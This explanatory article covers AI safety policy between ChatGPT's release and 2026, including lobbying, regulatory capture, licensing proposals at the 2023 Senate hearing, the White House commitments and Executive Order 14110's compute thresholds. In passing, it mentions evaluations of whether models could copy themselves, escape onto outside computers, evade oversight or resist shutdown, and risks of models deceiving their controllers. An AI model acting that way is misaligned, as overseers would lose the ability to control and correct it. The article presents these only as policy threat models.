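# How AI companies and governments shaped AI safety policy, from ChatGPT to the end of 2026

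## Government AI policy and company lobbying before ChatGPT

AI safety policy covers the laws, public promises and government tests through which states try to limit harm from advanced AI systems. Presidents and prime ministers took up the subject after 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text). The companies with most at stake were the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and, from 2023, xAI. In the four years after ChatGPT's release, they asked governments for some rules, fought others and made many voluntary commitments.

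The governments that AI companies dealt with in Washington, London and Brussels already had AI strategies and small units that prepared or coordinated policy but did not regulate. These governments had too few people with hands-on knowledge of the largest models.

### Washington, London and Brussels in November 2022

Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence, a joint unit of the business and culture ministries, was responsible for overseeing the National AI Strategy and encouraging responsible use of the technology (Office for Artificial Intelligence, *About us*). In January 2022 the minister George Freeman could not yet give Parliament the office's budget for the coming year because departmental planning was still under way (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The cross-government group that the office had set up to deliver the strategy ceased to exist in March 2022,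 and the National Audit Office (2024) later found that the July 2022 action plan contained no outcome measures. For a sense of scale, a neighbouring body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff at the end of the 2022–23 financial year (ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025).

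UK ministers had seen little need for new laws. At a House of Lords Liaison Committee hearing, *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), Caroline Dinenage, then digital minister, said existing laws, such as those on data protection and equality, were sufficient "for now". Lorna Gratton, co-head of the Office for AI, said each sector's regulator decided what that sector needed.

The office took outside advice from the AI Council, an independent expert panel. In December 2022 the council sent ministers a memo urging them to build national capability in foundation models, an older term for the multi-purpose models that EU law calls general-purpose AI models. In a follow-up briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), the council warned that a handful of large companies led the field because they had the computing power, data and skills, and that the gap would grow harder to close.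 It wanted a "proving ground" where researchers could test models before deployment, and better access to frontier expertise for policymakers. The government was short of such expertise. When an MP later asked how many AI researchers worked in Britain's new science department, the answer on Parallel Parliament mentioned only the 14 in the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the prime minister had launched in June 2023.

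The United States had a law on AI, the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect on 1 January 2021 and was mostly about research. *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (Parker, 2022) listed the act's purposes as American leadership in AI research, trustworthy AI and a prepared workforce. Lynne Parker directed the National AI Initiative Office, which the act placed under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. FedScoop described the office's task as coordinating AI research and policymaking across government, industry and academia.

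The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* section required the office to have "sufficient staff", some on loan from other agencies. But the office had no budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023). The office that coordinated federal nanotechnology research received $2.9 million from participating agencies in the 2020 financial year. For most of its existence, the AI office had three full-time equivalents, all on loan, and nine advisers in total. The government's own AI advisory committee asked for at least six permanent posts. The parent office was also stretched. It reported 26 full-time equivalents on its own budget in the 2022 financial year, while its staff list that October had 136 names. Borrowed officials, fellows and outside appointees accounted for much of the difference.

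The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had more technical knowledge, but it was a measurement and standards agency with no power to regulate AI companies. Fortune (2025) put its workforce at roughly 3,400, but only a few of those people worked on AI risk. Bajak's *Insider Q&A* for the Associated Press, published a year after NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, said that Elham Tabassi, who led the work, had "a small team and tight deadlines". The framework, which was still a draft in November 2022, gave organisations a voluntary method for finding, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. NIST developed it with extensive public comment. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) reported that a federal audit of February 2023 had found that NIST could plan better for its future workforce.

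The EU had gone furthest towards binding rules. A European Commission unit under Kilian Gross had drafted a White Paper on AI, drawing on the work of an outside expert group, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed a law on the risks of "specific uses of AI" (ZEW, *Kilian Gross CV*). Obligations would depend on how a system was used. Software that screens job applicants would carry heavy obligations because a bad decision can deprive someone of a job, while a spam filter would carry almost none. This scheme is poorly suited to a model that can screen applicants, write software and draft poems. The Parliament and the member states, which were still negotiating in November 2022, later added separate rules for such models. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credited the EU with generally high regulatory capacity but noted doubts about how much its regulators knew about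 AI. The EU's AI Office, which now employs more than 140 people according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, did not yet exist.

### From promise to licence

Policy instruments such as NIST's framework and the Commission's proposal differ in how much they require of a company and in who decides whether it has complied.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty of its own. The company has a say in the wording and usually judges its own performance. Breaking the promise damages the company's reputation and may lead to a consumer-protection case if the promise misled customers. A voluntary standard is somewhat more demanding, because the company works through a list written by someone else.

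A disclosure duty legally requires a company to report particular facts to a regulator or the public, such as how it trained a model, what its safety tests found, or which serious accidents followed. The company may still release any model it likes. Complying takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, and a false report exposes the company to penalties.

Testing requires the company to let outsiders examine the product. In pre-deployment testing, a government body examines a model before the public can use it. Much depends on the terms. The law may require a company to grant access, or the company may choose to. Examiners may get weeks or days, and they may see the model with or without the filters that block dangerous answers. If a bad result does not stop the release, the company still decides whether to go ahead. The AI Council mentioned two related but milder measures. In a sandbox,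 a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. Market surveillance means checking products already on sale.

Under a licensing system, releasing a model, or even training one, is illegal until a regulator gives permission. The regulator can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence later. Governments regulate medicines this way. Companies face delay and uncertainty as well as paperwork, which a large company can handle more easily than a start-up.

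Lawmakers also have to choose who bears a duty and what triggers it. They can place the duty on the developer of a model or on the downstream businesses that turn the model into products. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the downstream businesses. The trigger can be a particular use, as in the Commission's proposal, or a compute threshold. Under a compute threshold, the rule covers any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), however it is used.

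The stronger instruments also require more expertise from the state. Officials can collect promises without knowing much about language models, but to judge a licence application they must be able to tell whether the company's account of its model is true. In late 2022, few officials could have done that without asking the companies.

### How companies reach policymakers

Registered lobbying leaves more records than any other channel of company influence. A company pays its own staff or an outside firm to argue its case to legislators and officials, often in private meetings but also at dinners and briefings. Companies also lobby through trade associations, which speak for a whole industry, so no single member has to put its name to an unpopular position. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024), a study of industry influence that draws on 17 expert interviews,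 notes that an association can give officials the impression of a consensus even when its largest members steered the decision.

Consultation responses are more open, since anyone may comment when NIST or the Commission publishes a draft. But unlike a small charity, a company with a policy department can answer every draft at length. Advisory seats involve companies earlier, while officials are still defining the problem. Industry is well represented on European committees and expert groups, according to *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023). The paper recommends that one such group consult industry representatives as outside experts when needed, but give them no permanent seat.

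People also move between government and companies. A former congressional aide who joins a company brings contacts and knowledge of how a bill came about, and an engineer who joins a ministry brings skills and perhaps old loyalties. Research funding influences policy more slowly. University groups that study large models often depend on companies for money or computing power, and Wei and colleagues class academics, along with think tanks and the media, as intermediaries through whom industry reaches policymakers. A chief executive can also telephone a minister directly, while few civil society groups can count on getting a call returned.

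A dispute in the United States shows how thin government staffing creates an opening for outside funders. The White House science office had long filled posts with people paid by other organizations. Federal rules let certain nonprofits, but not companies, lend staff in this way. In March 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had given money to one of these nonprofits, the Federation of American Scientists, to support the salaries of more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration. At least two worked in the science office, one of them as chief of staff for six weeks.

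The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, objected that such staff could shape policy in fields where Schmidt had investments. His organisation, Schmidt Futures, denied any undue influence. It called the office "chronically underfunded" and pointed out that 20 other organisations or initiatives had contributed to the same fund. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether anyone had broken conflict-of-interest rules. It established that the office depended on outside money, and it cited press reports and a whistleblower complaint that described warnings from the office's own lawyers. It did not identify any policy that changed because of the outside money.

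### What the lobbying records reveal

In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists to file quarterly reports. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists, the total spent, the subjects and often the bill numbers, and the chambers or agencies contacted. It does not name the individual officials contacted or show whether the company wanted a bill passed, defeated or amended. It also gives a single total for all subjects, so readers cannot separate a company's spending on AI lobbying from its spending on tax or cloud contract lobbying. People need not register as lobbyists if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their working time for a client, which exempts most chief executives.

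In the EU Transparency Register, organisations declare their interests, the laws they track, the people involved and their own estimate of what they spend on lobbying each year. The Commission also publishes the meetings that commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general hold with lobbyists. In 2022 this duty did not cover heads of unit, the level at which officials had drafted the AI Act. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* put the combined yearly lobbying spending of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft at about €22.5 million in the EU, against some €56 million in the United States in 2020. Both sums cover every subject on which the companies lobbied, not only AI.

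British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each entry gives the date or month, the organisation and the purpose, which is often as brief as "to discuss AI". The lists contain no spending figures and leave out most civil servants' meetings. A separate statutory register covers consultants who lobby ministers for clients, but a company's own policy staff do not have to join it.

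The records show who had access and how often, and roughly how much money went into lobbying. What a company asked for usually stays private unless the company publishes it, a journalist obtains it or someone gets it through a freedom of information law. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts because most information about industry influence is not public.

### Regulatory capture

People who distrust this contact between companies and governments often call it regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues use the term more strictly, for a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms. Their definition excludes bad laws that officials wrote without any help from industry, and heavy lobbying that fails or leads to a good law.

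The definition is also broader than common usage. In the classic account, which dates back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, established firms welcome strict rules such as licences because these keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues include the opposite case, in which companies get rules weakened or blocked. Capture can occur in the text of a rule, in lax or uneven enforcement, or in the design of regulatory institutions.

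Applying the definition is hard. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, observes that social scientists have struggled to identify capture empirically. AI makes the problem worse because governments need the companies' knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for expertise, and these companies have interests of their own. Suppose a developer's engineers explain to officials how they test whether a model will help users with chemical weapons, and the officials write that test into a rule. The public has gained from cooperation if the test is sound, but the meeting was a step towards capture if the test misses the real danger and mainly burdens competitors who work differently. In either case, an outsider sees only an entry in a meetings list and a rule that resembles the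 company's existing practice.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held up the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a template for regulating AI. He may have been supporting strong privacy law. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* cites analysts who suspected that Google liked the law because it could afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals. Both readings could be correct, but the test is how the resulting policy affects the public, whatever Pichai's motive. Applying that test requires knowing what the rule would have looked like without the company's influence and agreeing on what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

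A company that wants no rules at all can also use the accusation in lobbying, by claiming that a competitor who supports rules is trying to capture the regulator. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate actors were sincere in making such accusations, which seemed to serve their own interests.

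## Company leaders ask to be regulated, November 2022 to June 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one that first powered ChatGPT. Later that month an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. Business2Community (2023) reported that over 1,100 people from the technology industry had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By mid-May about 27,000 people had signed, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was one of them.

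Political leaders soon wanted to hear from the companies directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company had discussed AI with the president, the vice president and senior White House officials earlier in May. The White House asked leading companies for safety commitments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded in a policy paper, *Governing AI* (2023). He promised that Microsoft would apply NIST's voluntary risk framework to all of its AI services and that experts from outside the product team would probe each high-risk system for flaws before release. Those experts could be Microsoft employees. The White House collected a wider set of commitments in July.

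Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in London on 24 May, while his government was setting up its AI taskforce. At the end of May, company leaders signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

### What Altman asked the Senate for

Altman made his most detailed requests on 16 May 2023, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified alongside him. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

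None of the three witnesses pressed for the pause. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he still opposed a pause because he did not see what would happen after it ended. He preferred safety standards that a model would have to pass. Marcus said he had signed the pause letter mainly to draw attention to the problem. He wanted to hold back the release of products to something like 100 million people without outside review. Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would not wait, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody was going to pause.

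Licensing got a much warmer reception. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The agency would enforce safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that neither the company nor the agency alone would decide whether a model had passed.

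Altman was more cautious in his written testimony. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" and did not mention a new agency. Registration is a much lighter requirement than licensing, because a company only has to tell the government that its model exists. A law that required only registration would have met Altman's written request, but not the one he made aloud to Kennedy.

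Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest trigger would be the amount of computing power used in training, with a threshold regulators could raise or lower. He preferred a trigger based on what a model can do, and gave two examples off the cuff: helping to create novel biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people.

Both examples are hard to use as triggers, because Altman wanted the licence to cover development as well as release, and nobody can test what a model can do before it exists. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so compute is a cruder but workable trigger. Marcus had also just told the senators about an experiment, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models shifted their users' views. If that result held up, a persuasion trigger might have applied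 to models already in use.

Altman wanted licensing for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that it was "not for what these models are capable of today". Six days later he and two co-founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect systems above a threshold, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The founders wanted developers below the threshold to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies.

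That fits poorly with an answer Altman had given Blumenthal, who asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models, like nutrition labels on food. Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important. He may have meant that companies should arrange their own audits. But a senator at the hearing could have concluded that OpenAI wanted mandatory checks on ChatGPT, even though its published position was that it did not want them.

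One weakness of the comparison with the IAEA was that the agency had trouble carrying out its inspections. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* pointed out that North Korea joined the agency in 1974, later expelled its inspectors and left in 1994, and that budget cuts had since made it harder for the agency to keep up with inspections.

### Microsoft's and IBM's alternatives

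Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside backer, published Smith's paper on 25 May. Smith proposed different duties for the industry's applications, models and infrastructure. Existing laws would govern most applications, and agencies and courts would be better trained to enforce them. A new agency would license highly capable models. Data centres would have duties too, and AI that controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or water system, could run only in licensed data centres. That AI would also need a "safety brake", a way for people to slow it down or switch it off. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) described the plan as also requiring licences for the data centres that train and run powerful models.

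Microsoft had a commercial interest in licensing because it sells cloud computing. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on machines in Microsoft's Iowa data centre. Smith wrote that a licensed operator would not have to be a cloud company of Microsoft's size, since a utility could build its own facility and qualify. The utility would still have to pay to qualify, and some utilities would presumably rent space from a company that already had a licence.

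IBM wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach Montgomery called "precision regulation". Congress would define the riskiest uses, and companies would have to assess the effects of their systems in those uses and disclose when a customer was dealing with a machine. She cited the EU's draft AI Act as a model. This approach suited IBM, which sells to businesses and had no mass-market chatbot. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so defining risky uses would not settle what to do about the tool.

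Montgomery's answers on whether to create an agency shifted as senators pressed her. She told Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that she did not think the country needed one, and conceded only that some AI tools might require a licence. She wanted to build on existing regulators, but agreed when Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said they lacked money and legal powers. She later answered "absolutely" when Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

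The plans differed most in how they would have treated products already in use. Marcus's proposal, based on how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, is a useful comparison because he had no model to sell.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What would trigger the main duties | Effect on systems in use in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new US agency, and eventually an international one | Dangerous capabilities, or compute as a substitute | No licence |
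| Microsoft | A new agency for models, existing agencies for most applications | A highly capable model, or control of critical infrastructure | Existing law for most applications; models at GPT-4's level the likeliest to need a licence |
| IBM | Mostly existing agencies | A high-risk use, such as election information | New duties for any system in such a use, however simple |
| Marcus | A new cabinet-level agency | Release to a very large public | Monitoring, with a power to recall products |

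The entry for GPT-4 under Microsoft's plan is an inference. Smith used GPT-4 as his example of a powerful model, but he also cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which found that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight or resist being shut down. OpenAI asked for the most demanding form of regulation, a licence, but exempted everything it was then selling, while IBM asked for weaker duties that would have applied immediately.

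### "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out the case for regulating the most advanced models. Its 24 authors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, and they stated that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and deceiving the people who are supposed to control the model.

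They gave three reasons why such models need rules of their own. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Models can also spread quickly. For example, a developer may put one online for anyone to download, and any safeguard then depends on whoever holds a copy.

The authors proposed three building blocks for regulation:

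- a process in which experts from many organisations write safety standards and keep them up to date;
- registration and reporting duties, along with protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators can see what developers are doing;
- a means of making developers comply with the standards.

For the last of these, the mildest option they considered was voluntary certification, but they doubted it would be enough. A supervisory authority could instead find and punish violations, or the state could require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. The initial standards they suggested would have a developer assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide whether to deploy it, and repeat the assessment when new information emerged.

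Anderljung and colleagues also addressed the weakness in Altman's capability trigger. Their definition covered models that could have dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone had found any yet, because some precautions have to come before training. Very large amounts of computing power would be a first sign that a model might qualify. They admitted that better data or algorithms could produce an equally capable model with less computing power, and that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

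They did not think existing models had abilities this dangerous, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Their advice was much more urgent than Altman's remark to Hirono that the systems he had in mind might be a long way off. They were less definite about how to design licensing, warning that regulators could stifle innovation by overregulating or fall behind the technology by moving too slowly.

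### Would licensing protect the companies that asked for it?

Several people at the hearing worried that licences would help the companies already in the lead. Marcus described a form of regulatory capture in which the government appears to act but only keeps out "the little players", who cannot meet the requirements. Blumenthal said that rules can enable "the big guys to get bigger". Altman agreed that this was a danger and said it had clearly happened with regulation before.

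The economic argument rests on fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. Suppose that a licence application, with its tests, auditors and lawyers, costs $10 million. That is 1 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $1 billion, and half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Delay also hurts the start-up more, because it is spending its investors' money while it waits for approval, whereas the established company has income from its existing products. Some founders will decide not to enter the market for these reasons.

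Altman replied that the start-up would not need a licence. He told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects (which let anyone download and modify a model) should have room to work. This answers the objection fairly well for a business that builds a product on someone else's model or trains a modest model of its own.

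The threshold does less for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI. Such a company starts below the threshold but has to cross it to catch up, so it takes on the full cost of licensing just as it becomes a serious rival. Altman told Ossoff that a compute limit might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. A lower limit would extend the licence requirement to cheaper models and probably to smaller companies. He also said that even small developers would have to comply with some rules, since a small model can do great harm.

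But training a leading model is already so expensive that a licence might make little difference. If a training run costs $100 million, the hypothetical $10 million application adds a tenth to the cost. Altman expected only a small number of companies to train the most advanced models because of the resources required. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, by Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek, supports him, arguing that high training costs and low running costs push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Korinek was also one of the main contributors to "Frontier AI Regulation". He and Vipra warned that leading companies might lobby for rules that deter competitors, and that a concentrated market could lead to more regulatory capture. They still concluded that regulators might need to treat the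 producers of the most advanced models much like public utilities, because weak competition does little to discipline them.

Rules can also favour one business model over another, regardless of the cost of compliance. Smith wanted companies that deal directly with customers to know who is using a powerful model, much as banks must check who holds an account. OpenAI could do this because customers reached its best models through its own service. A developer that lets people download its model has no list of users and, if it loses its licence, cannot take the model back. An exemption for small companies would not help a large open-source developer. Safety may justify the difference in treatment if openly available models are more dangerous, but the rule would suit OpenAI and Microsoft either way.

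The objection to licensing is therefore strongest for would-be rivals near the frontier and for open-source developers, and weak for the many small companies that Altman mentioned. None of this shows that OpenAI aimed to keep rivals out. Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, although its investors stood to profit. Marcus, who had criticised the company in his opening statement, said near the end of the hearing that he could tell from the next seat that Altman's fears were sincere. No licensing law existed in mid-2023, so there was not yet the kind of policy outcome that Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires.

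### What senators made of it

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the session historic. He could not remember when large companies had last come before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". By contrast, he said, Congress had given the young social media industry legal protection and room to grow, and he disliked the results. Other senators from both parties cited the same failure, which helps explain why they welcomed the request for regulation.

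Some of the senators had already spoken privately with Altman. Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for talking with senators, and Booker said his own conversations had given him faith in Altman's values. The transcript does not record what Altman asked for in those meetings. In the same period, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels over the AI Act.

Blumenthal said he had often heard industries claim to favour rules, "but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule on offer. He sensed that the willingness was genuine this time, but he had doubts about the government. Congress could create ten agencies, he said, and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientists of their own. An exchange between Kennedy and Altman supported his concern. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, and Altman said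 that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else was qualified, and Altman offered to send him some names.

Hawley, the panel's senior Republican, had less faith in agencies, which he said usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Altman seemed surprised and asked whether people couldn't already sue, though he agreed clearer laws would help. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow to be the main remedy, since a case can take a decade.

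Graham was the most enthusiastic about licences. He compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires permission, and wanted an agency that could put a developer out of business. Altman agreed that the agency should have that power. O'Brien (2023), covering the hearing for the Associated Press, noted that Altman and other industry leaders had welcomed some form of oversight but cautioned against rules they considered heavy-handed.

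Hawley came to support licensing within four months, when he and Blumenthal proposed a framework that combined licences with an independent oversight body. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) endorsed the approach in September.

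## The White House commitments and executive order of 2023

While senators debated licences, the White House sought voluntary commitments from companies, which it could obtain without Congress. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, showed President Joe Biden ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to a profile shared by the newsletter Ben's Bites. Creative Collaboration's *Kids and AI* (2025) noted that Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work with companies on the commitments.

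Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI that June, described how the commitments were made in Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought in the chief executives in May to discuss the need for commitments. White House staff then worked on them with the companies, which therefore had a hand in the wording, and the companies returned in July with the finished promises. In an August interview carried by The Independent, the Associated Press asked Prabhakar which commitments had been harder to get. She named none, and said market realities limited how far any company could go.

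Biden announced the commitments on 21 July with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact plan for holding the companies to the commitments, although chief of staff Jeff Zients said it would use every means it had. In September Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo convened eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

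### The eight promises

In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt, much as OpenAI had wanted existing systems to be exempt from licensing. For the September signatories, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's most advanced model. Without that change, a company whose models never matched GPT-4 would have promised very little about them.

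The companies promised to:

1. **Test models before release.** Both staff and outsiders would do "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its flaws. They would look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias. This was partly existing practice, since the Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 and Claude.
2. **Share information about dangers** with one another and with governments, and set up or join a forum for this. The forum was new. The shared standards could be existing ones, such as the NIST framework that Microsoft had already promised to apply.
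3. **Protect unreleased model weights**, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Companies would limit access and watch for insider threats, with protections in line with those for their most valuable trade secrets. For a company with good security, this restated existing practice.
4. **Reward outsiders who report flaws.** Adding AI systems to an existing bug-bounty programme was enough.
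5. **Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images**, through watermarks or records of origin, and build tools to check whether a company's own system had made something. This was the clearest new engineering task, but it had no deadline and covered only systems introduced after the watermark was ready.
6. **Publish a report with each significant new model**, covering its abilities, limits, safety tests and effects on society. Buchanan credited civil society with the idea of such reports, often called model cards. The format was familiar, and the novelty lay in promising one every time.
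7. **Prioritise research on societal risks**, including bias and privacy, and support the teams that deal with abuse. The companies committed to this only "generally", with no minimum budget or staff, so they could satisfy it by continuing existing work.
8. **Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change**, and support education about AI. Much of this was already in the companies' commercial interest.

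No company had to give the government access to a model or hold back a model that failed a test. Buchanan told an interviewer that companies did not send their reports to the White House first, because they had made the promises to the public as well as to the president. Anyone could read the reports and hold the companies to account. He pointed to the lengthy reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had since published.

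Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House had described them in similar terms. Nonnecke was more positive in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), though she acknowledged that they were easy to criticise as weak, vague and late compared with the EU's coming law.

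Before the end of July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, through which they could share information as they had promised. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum also published technical reports, partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The largest developers thus helped fill in details that the White House had left open.

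### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but needs a statute to impose duties on companies. To impose them on AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers.

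The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer added safeguards to block dangerous answers.

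Such a company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers.

NIST had 270 days to write guidance on the tests. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-copying. Buchanan said the order used the act to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests", but this overstated the interim duty, because a company that had run no such tests would have had no results to hand over.

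Buchanan also said that the order did not limit what companies could develop. It required them to disclose information, a much weaker requirement than the licences that Altman and Smith had asked for. The order went further than the July commitments because the reports were compulsory and much more detailed, but companies had to give them only to the government, not to the public. Buchanan said officials had no legal power to make companies publish where their training data came from.

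Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. These rules resembled Smith's idea that suppliers of powerful AI should know their customers.

### What 10^26 operations means

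Altman had preferred a trigger based on capabilities but accepted compute as an easier alternative. The order defined the models it covered by their capabilities, but until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

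Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training process corrects its errors. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

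6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Halving the number of parameters and doubling the tokens gives the same total. But if the developer stopped the original run at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and the model would hardly differ. The exact cutoff is therefore rather arbitrary, which is one reason to let officials revise it. The Commerce Department was supposed to update the conditions regularly.

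The reporting threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 days. Real training falls well short of the maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the run would take about a month.

### Too much regulation or too little?

Buchanan said that companies had told the administration many times that they supported the AI Safety Institute, the new federal testing body, and that they had lent it expertise and promised it early access to their systems. He was describing how his own policy had been received, and developers gave up little by supporting an institute that could not block their products.

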